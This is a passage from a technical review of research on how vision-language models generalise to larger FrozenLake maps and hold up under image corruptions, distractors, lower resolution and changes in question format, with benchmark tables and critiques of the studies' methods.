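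Neuhaus and colleagues used FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The model receives a complete map and writes a list of moves to reach the goal. A program replays the moves and accepts any route that avoids the holes and ends on the goal, even if a shorter one exists. The team used SFT to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps, ranging from 100 maps of 3×3 cells to 400 of 6×6.

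The same map can reach the model in four formats. In the grid format, a small map looks like this, with P for the player, G for the goal and X for a hole:

```
. G .
. X .
. P X
```

In the coordinates format, the player is at (2,1), the goal at (0,1) and the holes at (1,1) and (2,2). Each pair gives the row and then the column, counting from zero at the top left. The description format describes the map in sentences, and the image format shows it as a picture.

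The team also varied the reasoning trace, the chain of thought that the model learns to write. A description trace explains each move in words: the goal is straight up, but a hole blocks the way, so go left. A coordinates trace lists the new positions after every move, and some traces do both. The longest traces imitate A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet examined and takes the most promising one first. On this map it works as follows:

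1. Take the start, (2,1). There are holes to the right and above, and the map ends below. Add (2,0), and record that the route to it came from (2,1).
2. Take (2,0). The only new open cell is (1,0), so add it.
3. Take (1,0). There is a hole to the right, so add (0,0).
4. Take (0,0) and add (0,1).
5. Take (0,1), which is the goal. The recorded links give the route: left, up, up, right.

### Larger maps and longer routes

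The choice of format made a large difference. The last column below gives results for the harder set mentioned earlier, with the start and goal at least six cells apart:

| Input | Reasoning trace | Accuracy on 3×3 to 6×6 (%) | On 7×7 to 10×10 | On 7×7 to 10×10, far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74 | 31 | 1 |
| Image | Description | 80 | 29 | 3 |
| Grid | Grid and description | 91 | 59 | 41 |
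| Coordinates | None | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| Coordinates | Description | 91 | 59 | 9 |
| Coordinates | Coordinates and description | 95 | 92 | 83 |
| Coordinates | A* | 98 | 89 | 74 |

The model with coordinates but no reasoning trace solved 60% of the larger maps, but only 7% when the start and goal were far apart. On the ordinary 10×10 maps, the start and goal were on average 4.5 cells apart, counting the larger of the row and column differences, and the training maps had distances of up to 5. The middle column of results therefore mostly tests whether extra cells confuse the model. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) tests a still milder change of size. Its FrozenLake models were trained on even sizes from 8×8 to 32×32 and also tested on the odd sizes in between.

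Neuhaus and colleagues isolated the effect of distance by placing the small training mazes inside 10×10 maps, so that every map was the same size, and training new models on them. Without a reasoning trace, the coordinates model solved 43% of maps at distance 5, the longest distance in training, and 1% at distance 6. With coordinates and description traces, accuracy was 74% at distance 5 and 75% at distance 6, then fell to 44% at distance 9.

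Models that explained their moves in words without updating the positions also dropped to about zero at distance 6, so writing a chain of thought was not enough by itself. Keeping a written record of the current position seems to be what helped, perhaps because each move then becomes a short problem similar to those in training.

Most maps have several correct routes, and training a model on every shortest route for the same 1,000 maps, instead of one route per map, also helped. With coordinates and description traces, accuracy on larger maps with far-apart endpoints rose from 83% to 91%. In the experiment with a fixed map size, average accuracy beyond the training distances rose from 55% to 85%.

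The extra routes also nearly tripled the number of training steps. This probably doesn't explain the gain, because training for longer on single routes made little difference. However, the team tested this only on maps of familiar sizes and ordinary larger maps. The result fits the finding by Hou and colleagues that SFT generalises better with more answers per question. The gain was less consistent in a newer model family, where adding every shortest route raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy beyond the training distances only from 68% to 71%.

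### Maps that need many turns

If the A* model had learned to run the algorithm reliably, it would solve any map, provided it had room to write out the search. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with maps on which every shortest route changes direction many times. The route in the example above has two turns, and only one of the 1,000 training maps needed five or more.

The A* model's accuracy was 46% on maps of familiar size that needed five turns, compared with 98% on the ordinary test. On larger maps, it was 11% with five turns and 1% with eight. The model had learned to write convincing A* traces but could not reliably carry out the search on these maps.

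The turns may not be the only cause, because the larger maps also had longer routes and more holes, which mean a longer search with more chances for an error. The shortest route on these maps averaged 12.6 moves when it had five turns and 17.4 when it had eight, compared with 3.5 for the training routes. Each map had about 20 holes, compared with about seven on ordinary larger maps, where roughly one cell in ten is a hole.

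Training the A* model further on 1,000 new maps, whose shortest routes use all four directions, recovered much of the lost accuracy. On larger maps of that kind, accuracy rose from 17% to 55%. On larger maps with five turns, it rose from 11% to 52%. The team had not selected the new maps for their turns, but a route in four directions needs at least three, so the maps probably gave the model some practice with turns. With only ten new maps, accuracy on larger four-direction maps fell to 10%.

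In the experiment with a fixed map size, the same extra training reduced accuracy at the original training distances from 88% to 71% for the model that wrote coordinates and descriptions.

### The disadvantage of image input

Without reasoning traces, the model given images scored 13 points lower than the model given text coordinates on maps of familiar sizes, and 29 points lower on ordinary larger maps. When the start and goal were far apart, models without traces did badly with either kind of input. More image training did not remove the drop in accuracy on larger maps. LatentUM, a model trained by another team on 18,000 FrozenLake examples, generates an internal picture of the map after each move. It solved 99% of maps at familiar sizes, but only 27% of the larger ones and 4% of those with the start and goal far apart.

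Neuhaus and colleagues did not combine image input with the coordinate traces that worked best for text. Their image models also used different training settings. An image model that first wrote down the position of every hole might have done much better.

Larger models often do something similar without being told to. In spring 2026, Rodríguez Salgado (2026, *From Pixels to BFS*) gave leading models 100 maze images. The models typically converted each image into a text grid and then searched it step by step. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the mazes, but only 15% with its reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% from images and 90% when given the correct text grid, so most of its failures came from misreading the image.

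### Adding a rule that cannot fail

The text versions of FrozenLake remove the need to see. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, did the reverse and took the reasoning away from the model. They used three tasks, each with its rule stated in the prompt:

- Addition: add two handwritten numbers.
- Parity: decide whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.
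- Shapes: decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

The training images had three objects (or three digits per number), and the test images had five or seven. The rule stayed the same, so this was a covariate shift.

Their own method, VLC, first asks a VLM to list the digits or objects, without asking for the answer. It then passes the list to a logical circuit, a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" operations that computes the rule exactly. For parity, the circuit computes

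y = n₁ ⊕ n₂ ⊕ … ⊕ nₘ

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. For the digits 1, 0, 0, it computes 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 and then 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. If the VLM misreads the first digit as 0, the circuit gives 0, which is the correct answer for the wrong digits.

Chen and colleagues compared VLC with several alternatives, all using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Prism also has the VLM list the objects, but a language model then applies the rule. In ViperGPT, GPT-4o writes a short program for each task, and the program calls an object detector and the VLM.

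| Accuracy (%) with 3 / 5 / 7 objects | Addition | Parity | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM without fine-tuning | 27 / 7 / 2 | 72 / 50 / 50 | 65 / 62 / 67 |
| VLM fine-tuned on the task | 80 / 3 / 1 | 100 / 47 / 52 | 100 / 64 / 58 |
| Prism | 50 / 46 / 31 | 51 / 50 / 51 | 58 / 55 / 56 |
| ViperGPT | 20 / 2 / 0 | 86 / 45 / 43 | 97 / 91 / 85 |
| VLC | 55 / 58 / 52 | 97 / 73 / 60 | 96 / 90 / 92 |
| VLC, VLM fine-tuned to list objects | 86 / 68 / 53 | 100 / 91 / 84 | 100 / 99 / 97 |

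The fine-tuned VLM was almost perfect at parity with three digits but no better than guessing with five or seven, so it had evidently not learned the rule. When a VLM was instead fine-tuned on images of the same size to list the objects, and the circuit applied the rule, the score with seven digits was 84%. Part of the advantage may come from richer training data, since a list of objects gives the model much more information about each image than a single answer does.

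Ordinary fine-tuning did not always fail. With InternVL3.5-8B in place of the Qwen model, the fine-tuned VLM scored 95% and 98% on shapes with five and seven objects, though its parity score remained at about 50%. The fine-tuned models also seem to have answered directly, without written steps, and the FrozenLake models trained to answer that way generalised badly too.

Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, included extra steps when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to decide whether an odd or even number of switches was pressed. The training data paired pictures of two to ten switches with a written description of where to look. The model was accurate within that range, but its accuracy still fell sharply with up to 20 switches. A small model that looked at one part of the picture at a time and updated a running memory stayed accurate.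 A model with the same kind of memory became less accurate when it was given the whole picture at once. How a model collects information from an image may therefore matter as much as how it combines that information.

The researchers gave the circuit the correct rule, so VLC's results do not show that any model learned one. They also had to supply a circuit of the right size, since a circuit built for three digits cannot take a fourth. For parity, a few lines of Python worked as well as the circuit.

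Getting the rule from ordinary language is harder, and a 7-billion-parameter language model mostly failed at it. Chen and colleagues asked the model to turn descriptions of the tasks into logical formulas, then compared the valid formulas with the correct rule over all possible inputs. The formulas matched the rule on 80% of inputs for parity, 45% for shapes and less than 1% for addition.

### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

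Because the circuit makes no mistakes, every wrong answer from VLC must come from misreading the image. On addition with seven-digit numbers, the VLM read both numbers correctly in about 52% of images, and VLC's accuracy was also 52%. Prism reads the images in the same way but scored 31%. So of every 100 images, Prism got roughly 48 wrong because the VLM misread a number and another 21 wrong because the language model added incorrectly. The second figure probably overstates the weakness of language models, since this one was prompted to give only the answer.

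A correct answer is weaker evidence that the model read the image correctly. On images with seven shapes, the VLM listed everything correctly only 62% of the time, but VLC answered 92% of the questions correctly. Many errors in the list did not change the yes-or-no answer.

The same reasoning helps to explain why ViperGPT's accuracy on three-digit addition fell when the digits looked different. It dropped from 19.71% to 0.60% when Chen and colleagues coloured the digits red, and to the same figure when they rotated them by 10 degrees. The program that GPT-4o had written was logically correct, so the likely cause is the models it used to find and read the digits. The detector had already struggled with the original images. The two changes also produced the same accuracy on parity, 73.12%. Identical results from such different changes are odd and might point to a fault in the set-up.

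The fine-tuned VLM handled these changes much better. Its accuracy on addition fell from 80% to 79% with red digits and to 64% with rotated ones. It was therefore fairly robust to changes in appearance but not to a change in the number of digits. On the shapes task, unfamiliar colours reduced its accuracy from 100% to 80%, and unfamiliar shapes reduced it to 73%.

In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same Sokoban boards as images and as text, with separate questions about locating a cell, predicting the result of one move and tracking a series of moves. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking located marked cells correctly 83% of the time in text but only 23% in images. To test a possible cause of this gap, the researchers added row and column labels to the images, and the figure rose to 75%. This suggests that the model's main difficulty was in counting rows and columns.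 Most of the other open models could not reliably predict a single move even from text, so better vision alone would not have helped them.

The team then trained only the vision module of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read boards. This raised the model's success at Sokoban from 6% to 20% when it could make a few moves at a time and see the updated board. Its success at solving mazes in a single attempt rose from 14% to 67%, although it had not trained on mazes. Training on complete Sokoban solutions brought no gain. This is stronger evidence than a gap between two scores, because training the suspected weakness improved the results.

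Even so, presenting a maze as text removes the need for vision but doesn't prevent reading errors. The original model located only about 78% of marked cells in the text mazes. It scored 49% on these mazes, lower than the repaired model's 67% on the same mazes as images.

A final score can also hide poor vision if the rest of the task is too hard. Before the repair, switching from text to images lowered the model's accuracy by 8 points on Sokoban, when it had to give the whole plan at once, and by 35 points on mazes. Its vision was no better on Sokoban, but it solved only 9% of those boards from text, so its accuracy could fall by at most 9 points.

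### Relevance to large general models

These experiments give strong evidence about causes. For example, when the FrozenLake models differ only in their reasoning traces, any difference in their results that is larger than the noise must come from the traces. But most of the models are small, and each learned one narrow task.

Some newer models, even small ones, behave differently. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B solved 98% of FrozenLake maps at familiar sizes and 78% of larger maps with the start and goal far apart. Fine-tuning it on coordinates and description traces, which had worked well for the older model, lowered its score on those larger maps to 50%. The untuned model solved 24% of larger maps with eight turns, compared with 1% for the older model trained on A* traces. Qwen3.5 may have seen many similar puzzles in pretraining, so maps that differ from the 1,000 training maps may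 not be new to it.

The largest models may have few of the visual problems that limit the small ones on these boards. When Zhang and colleagues asked for complete Sokoban solutions, GPT-6.1 solved 62% of the boards given as images and 66% of those given as text, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82% and 80%. Most of the two models' failures were in planning.

Simulated driving scenes are much harder for the VLM to read than grids. Chen and colleagues also tested VLC on these scenes, where the VLM has to identify 21 features, such as traffic lights and obstacles. It identified all 21 correctly in none of the images before fine-tuning and in 37% afterwards. An exact circuit for the traffic rules is of limited use when the VLM gets at least one feature wrong in most images.

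Grids also favour text, because a few coordinates can describe them completely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, trained a model that can draw pictures as part of its reasoning. Drawing did not notably improve its performance on mazes or Sokoban, but it clearly helped the model predict where the holes would be when a folded and punched sheet of paper was unfolded. On that task, reasoning with pictures needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match reasoning in text. The best reasoning format for FrozenLake could therefore be a poor choice for problems that are hard to put into words.

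## Stress tests that change the image

Researchers can generate any number of mazes from a rule, but not photographs or real charts. They can, however, take the images in an existing benchmark and alter them. The question and the official answer stay the same, so each question gives a pair of results, one for the clean image and one for the altered image. The drop in accuracy is then

drop = share of answers that change from right to wrong − share that change from wrong to right

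When a model answers the same questions about clean and altered images, and the altered images still contain the answers, any drop in accuracy beyond random variation must come from the alteration. Using the same questions also reduces that variation. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a mild alteration typically turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. With 869 questions, this gives the drop a standard error of about 0.6 points. With a separate set of 869 questions for each version of the images, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

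The comparison is not valid if the edit removes or changes the answer. For example, if the question is whether the tallest bar in the sales chart is on the left, mirroring the chart makes the official answer wrong.

### Mild and severe distortions

VLM-RobustBench alters the images for 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions with ten options. The 133 alterations include blur, noise, weather effects, compression, geometric distortion, covered areas, changes of colour or resolution, and added text. The main results are averages over nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models were told to answer with a single letter.

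| Average drop, in points | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Glass blur, mildest setting | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Elastic distortion, strongest setting | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Enlargement, strongest setting | 30.7 | 8.7 |

How bad an image looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. Darkening the MMBench images to a tenth of their brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The mildest glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels but leaves the scene easy to recognise, lowered it by five times as much. The team suggests that scrambling disrupts the small squares into which the encoder cuts an image, while darkening leaves the pattern within each square intact. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

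The strength labels may also be misleading. Glass blur hurt the Qwen models most at its mildest setting (7.0 points) and least at its strongest (4.1 points). The setting controls the amount of smoothing, so a stronger setting may partly hide the scrambled pixels. Moured and colleagues describe tests with people to set the levels, but VLM-RobustBench does not.

More generally, a stronger setting did not cause a larger drop in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The team argues that this reflects the models' true behaviour, because the alterations were the same in every run. But using the same alterations does not remove the uncertainty from testing only 532 questions. If the three strengths had no effect, chance would put them in the wrong order about five times in six. Many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro may therefore be noise around very small drops.

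Enlarging images caused the largest drops, although it should in principle remove nothing from them. The team attributes the drops to artefacts in the added pixels. The models' preprocessing may also handle very large images badly, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Flipping an image changes the correct answer to a question about left and right, and inverting its colours changes the answer to a question about the colour of a car. The team kept the original answers and describes no check for such cases. A model that described the altered image correctly would be marked wrong, so the 10-point drops probably overstate the models' weakness.

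### When a model barely needs the image

To detect models that look robust only because they ignore the image, the VLM-RobustBench team also withheld the images and calculated

visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy without images

Flipping images vertically removed a larger share of the average visual gain on MMMU-Pro (35%) than on MMBench (22%). The drop in points was smaller on MMMU-Pro, at 4.2 compared with 10.3 on MMBench, but the visual gain was also much smaller, at 11.9 points compared with 46.7.

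Qwen3-VL-4B is a more extreme case. Its worst drop was 26.3 points on MMBench and 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. The MMBench drop removed about 55% of the model's visual gain on that benchmark, while the MMMU-Pro drop removed all of its gain there, so that it scored slightly lower than with no image. Averaged over all 133 alterations, its MMMU-Pro score rose by about half a point.

The team tested two "thinking" models separately. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% and the instruct version 35.2%. Under the strongest enlargement, the scores were 26.9% and 26.3%, so the thinking version lost almost all of its lead. It probably had more accuracy to lose because it used the clean images more effectively, so the larger drop does not mean that reasoning makes a model's vision more fragile. Its average drop over all the alterations was 3.8 points, so it usually kept most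 of its lead.

### Text, charts and scientific images

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 18 systems on questions that require reading an image before reasoning about it. Its benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 482 questions about mostly text-based images, such as documents, receipts and handwriting, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The study altered the images in five ways, each at three strengths: glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow, and a colour shift that moves the red, green and blue parts of the image a few pixels apart.

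Their main measure of risk is worst-case retention, the lowest accuracy under any of the 15 conditions divided by accuracy on clean images. It averaged 0.826 on the text-based images and 0.676 on the charts, tables and diagrams. The colour shift was one of the main causes of the difference, and several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on the second group. Thin lines and small coloured labels carry much of the information in a chart, so a shift of a few pixels can greatly reduce accuracy.

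| Charts, tables and diagrams | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst-case retention | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 78.2 | 0.624 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 0.717 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 0.860 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct | 49.4 | 0.632 | 31.2 |
| Text extraction program + GPT-5.1 | 26.4 | 0.805 | 21.2 |

The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B did best on clean images but fell well behind Gemini 3 Flash in the worst case. It kept almost the same share of its accuracy as the instruct version did, so it remained far more accurate than that version. The last system in the table extracts the text from the image and gives GPT-5.1 only that text. Averaged over the 15 conditions, it kept 98% of its clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams, the highest figure of all 18 systems. It had little accuracy to lose, because text extraction discards most of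 a chart even when the image is clean.

Cheng and colleagues chose the five alterations from 18 candidates after a pilot study with 100 questions and six models. They sensibly left out pixelation because it made the text unreadable, and so the answer unrecoverable. But they also favoured alterations that caused large drops and separated the models well, so the results do not estimate the loss on an ordinary bad photograph. Ordinary photographs can also have several faults at once. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.1, snow and pixelation together lowered the score by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, although several other pairs lowered it by less than the sum of theirs.

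The drops were often smaller in *BRUCE*, which tests seven models on chemistry and maths images. Blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 87.2% to 84.2% on the chemistry questions in ScienceQA, and from 69.6% to 68.6% on MathVista.

Other results from BRUCE are hard to interpret as evidence of robustness. LLaVA-NeXT scored 39.4% on the ScienceQA questions with and without corruption, perhaps because it hardly used the images. On a harder chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with clean images but 13.6% when the researchers cut away parts of them. The researchers say an implementation error does not explain the result, partly because the 0% recurred in repeated runs. However, they used the same prompts and answer-reading program each time, so a fault in either would have recurred too.

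The cropping tests also show why an altered image must still contain the information needed to answer the question. When the researchers cropped progressively more of the MathVista images from one side, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy fell from 71.9% to an average of 34.4%, while GPT-4.1's barely changed, from 60.2% to 59.7%. InternVL's drop might be a reasonable response to missing evidence, while GPT-4.1 might have been able to answer many of the questions from the text or from a small part of the image.

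### Fewer pixels

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how image resolution affects eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. The researchers started with large, sharp images and discarded questions that both GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-72B could answer without seeing the images. They shrank the images for the remaining 1,200 questions to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. Qwen2.5-VL scored 36.2% at 112 pixels and 60.9% at 1,232.

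In linear fits to all the models' results, going from the smallest to the largest image size adds about 46 points on reading text but only 2 on coarse perception, which requires a general impression of the scene. Much of the loss on text is unavoidable because nobody can read small print at 112 pixels.

Li and colleagues measure instability by adding up the changes in accuracy, whether up or down, from each image size to the next. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL was the least stable model, with a total of 29.9 points. But its accuracy was 23.7 points higher at the largest size than at the smallest, so about four fifths of its "instability" was the benefit of sharper images. The most stable model, mPLUG-Owl3, scored between 33% and 41% at every size. They recognise that its stability is probably not true robustness. The same problem weakens their broader conclusion that models must trade peak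 accuracy against robustness to resolution.

Qwen2.5-VL scored 53.2% with 448-pixel images and 44.5% with 224-pixel images. When a program enlarged the 224-pixel images to 448 pixels and filled in plausible detail, the score rose to 47.3%, recovering about a third of the loss.

### Clear images with irrelevant details

Another kind of stress test keeps the image sharp but adds something irrelevant. For instance, a note beside the sales chart might say, correctly, that the shop hired most of its staff in February. The biggest rise in sales is still in April, but a model might use the note to choose its answer.

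*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, a benchmark of images with added distractors. Experts first added distractors to 100 images from MathVision, MathVista and MMMU. GPT-5.5 used these as examples to write instructions for further edits, which an image generator carried out. The experts then checked that each distractor was true and irrelevant and left the answer unchanged, and 506 images passed.

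Six of the ten models are reasoning versions of two base models, which allows a useful comparison. Five groups of developers had each trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason, using their own methods.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | With distractor (%) | Share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 92.1 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 90.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 88.1 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 85.6 |
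| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 85.2 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct | 84.8 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 95.6 |

All six reasoning models retained a smaller share of their accuracy than their base models. When Sun and colleagues applied ordinary corruptions to the same 506 images, the reasoning models instead retained on average 1.3 points more than their base models. On about 15,000 questions from eight benchmarks, the reasoning and base models were similarly robust to corruption. That comparison is imperfect because one of the 20 corruptions removed the image completely, which tests guessing.

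Reasoning training therefore seems to make models more distractible without making them more sensitive to poor image quality. Five of the six results in this direction share one base model, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be. For the Qwen3-VL pair, the drops are about 6 and 20 questions. MMR1 still scored higher than its base model with the distractors present.

In its written reasoning, GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its correct ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B's thinking version, the figures were 68% and 32%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models often treat the distractor as evidence. This may be true, but a mention doesn't prove that the distractor caused the error. The thinking version mentioned the distractor and answered wrongly in 12.8% of cases, but its accuracy fell by only 4.0 points, so it probably got many of those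 questions wrong on the clean images too.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, found that visual distractors lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning, whereas distracting text lengthened it in earlier work on language models. Limiting the length of the chain of thought would therefore be unlikely to help much.

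*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added distractions to the images and text of science questions. Most models did worse, and distracting text generally did more harm than distracting images. *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) had found the same difference across ten models. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was among the more robust models in the 2026 study. This is consistent with Distract-Bench, because o4-mini may be more robust than other companies' models but less robust than it would be without reasoning training. Prompts designed to counter the distractions helped only modestly.

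### Scenes that contradict expectation

A model can also go wrong by relying on what is usually true. A model that answers that a banana is yellow will nearly always be right, whether or not it used the image. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore tested eight models on ContraSense, a benchmark of images showing things like a black banana, a cat larger than a building and a burning ice cube. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, and an image generator produced the pictures. Five people then corrected or removed faulty items, leaving 4,698 of 18,000 candidates.

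GPT-4.1 also had the highest score of the eight models, at 60.0%, compared with 96.0% for people. Each image comes with six questions, and a model's score for the image is its lowest score on any of them, so one wrong answer reduces the image's score to zero. If errors were independent, a model that answered 92% of the individual questions correctly would score about 60%. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

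GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on a comparison set of ordinary scenes, 26 points higher. But the images and some of the questions were different, so this was not a paired test. The models averaged over 95% on one question type used only in the ordinary set, even when Lin and colleagues replaced the image with random noise. If models almost always answer one of the six questions correctly, a score of 60% rises to about 65%, assuming the other five are equally hard. That would explain only a small part of the gap.

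The results within ContraSense show which kinds of oddity were hardest. GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% when an object was in an unlikely place, but 45.5% when it was in an impossible state or had the wrong function, as with the burning ice. Most models selected the last of the five options too rarely, and the scoring program recorded the first option whenever it could not find an answer. Both problems may have lowered the models' scores.

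### Training on disturbed images and video

Video adds camera movement and temporary obstructions. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) added 12 kinds of disturbance, including fog, glare, shaking and passing objects, to about 9,000 videos with 52,000 questions. Many of the questions concern navigation. In one, the correct answer was to go straight ahead, but Qwen2.5-VL chose to turn right in fog. Accuracy fell by 11 to 17% for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, and by up to 35% for open models.

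He and colleagues also used RL to make models more robust. Their method, ROVA, works roughly as follows:

1. Make a disturbed copy of a training video.
2. Have the model judge how difficult the copy is. Discard the easy ones and save the hardest for later.
3. Let the model answer the question for both versions.
4. Reward it when its reasoning and answer for the disturbed video agree with those for the clean one.

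ROVA raised accuracy by at least 24% relative to models such as Qwen2.5-VL. For a model that starts at 40%, that would mean about 50%. Accuracy on clean videos also improved, which makes the cause harder to identify, because some of the gain may come from extra training on similar videos and questions rather than from the disturbances. The fairest comparison would be with a model given the same RL on clean videos alone.

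Rewarding agreement can also do harm when the disturbance removes the answer. ROVA randomly shuffles the frames of disturbed videos during training. The shuffled frames may no longer show which way a car turned, for example. A model rewarded for repeating its earlier answer might then learn to guess confidently when it would be safer to say the video is unclear.

Li and colleagues tried a simpler approach, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on spatial reasoning questions with images at mixed resolutions. Its average accuracy on Res-Bench rose from 48.6% to 50.8%. Most of the gain came from questions about objects and their relations, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7%. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the other five abilities and did not change on reading text, the ability that declines most at low resolution. The total change in accuracy between neighbouring image sizes fell only from 22.4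 to 22.0 points. The model evidently learned the spatial task, but there is little sign that it became better at handling small images in general.

Other methods have the model reason about the damage to the image. In *Robust-R1* (2025), the model describes how the image is degraded before it answers. In *Robust-U1* (2026), the model restores the image and reasons over the damaged and restored versions together. Performance fell significantly when the researchers withheld the restored image. However, restoration can invent details. A sharpened axis label that shows the wrong number could be worse than a blurred one, because the image would give neither the model nor the user any sign of the error.

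### Blurred charts and unfamiliar charts

A model trained on some corruptions may well cope with others, but that doesn't mean it will cope with new subject matter. Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between image classifiers' resistance to artificial corruptions and their robustness to new photographs.

BRUCE includes ChemVLM-8B, a model specialised in chemistry. Corrupting the images lowered its accuracy on the ScienceQA questions from 77.7% to 73.7%, while the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B, a general model of similar size, fell only from 85.1% to 84.0%. Extra training in chemistry did not visibly protect ChemVLM-8B against poor images, but this is weak evidence because the two models differ in many ways.

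Blurring a sales chart can show whether a model still reads the bars when the image is poor, but not whether it could interpret a hospital chart, however many kinds of blur the test includes.

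## Tests that change the wording, answer format or test setup

A model's answer can also change when the image stays the same. In a format shift, for example, one user might ask in which month the shop's sales rose most, while another asks the same question but gives four months to choose from. The test setup can also differ, because developers decide which instructions, tools and memory a model gets.

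### Equivalent questions about left and right

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested whether models could tell which of two objects on a table was on the left. Their dataset, TableTest, has 4,032 computer-generated images covering every arrangement of two objects from a set of 64. They chose three small models, all now old, that could name the individual objects at least 96% of the time. Two of them, Llama 3.2 and Idefics2, did as follows on four of the eight prompts:

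| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2, image | Idefics2, image | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left or to the right of B? | 98 | 85 | 98 | 100 |
| True or false: A is to the left of B | 86 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| Choose a correct statement from four | 86 | 84 | 93 | 95 |
| Choose a statement that does not hold from four | 44 | 43 | 85 | 86 |

In the text version, a short description replaced the image. Two of the four statements are always true and two are false, so guessing would score 50% on each of these prompts. The other four prompts added an option or left blanks to fill in, so their scores are harder to compare.

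Llama 3.2 almost always recognised left and right when asked directly, and it usually handled "does not hold" when given a description. It failed when it had to do both with an image. The third model, InstructBLIP, scored 50% on the true-or-false prompt, but it judged 73% of the true statements correctly and only 23% of the false ones. It apparently favoured "true" whatever the image showed.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

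Removing the options lowers a score even if the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. Its expected score is

multiple-choice score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A model that can answer 40% of questions without seeing any options would score 55% on a four-option test if it guessed the rest at random. If it could also rule out two wrong options on each question it guessed, it would score 70%. A large drop in score when the options are removed may therefore reflect the loss of correct guesses and of hints from the options.

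*SpatiaLab* (2026) has 1,400 questions about position, depth, size, navigation and similar topics. Models' scores were about 10 to 25% lower in free response than in multiple choice. The best free-response score was 40.93%, by GPT-5-mini. If a model answered that share of multiple-choice questions correctly and guessed the rest from four options, it would score about 56%, so guessing alone could explain a drop of 15 points. People scored only 64.93% in free response, so the questions may be ambiguous or the marking strict.

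Free-response answers are hard to mark reliably. A program that compares text may reject "the fourth month" when the official answer is "April", and a language model acting as judge also makes mistakes. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) therefore recommends converting free-response questions to multiple choice, and describes a way to generate plausible wrong options.

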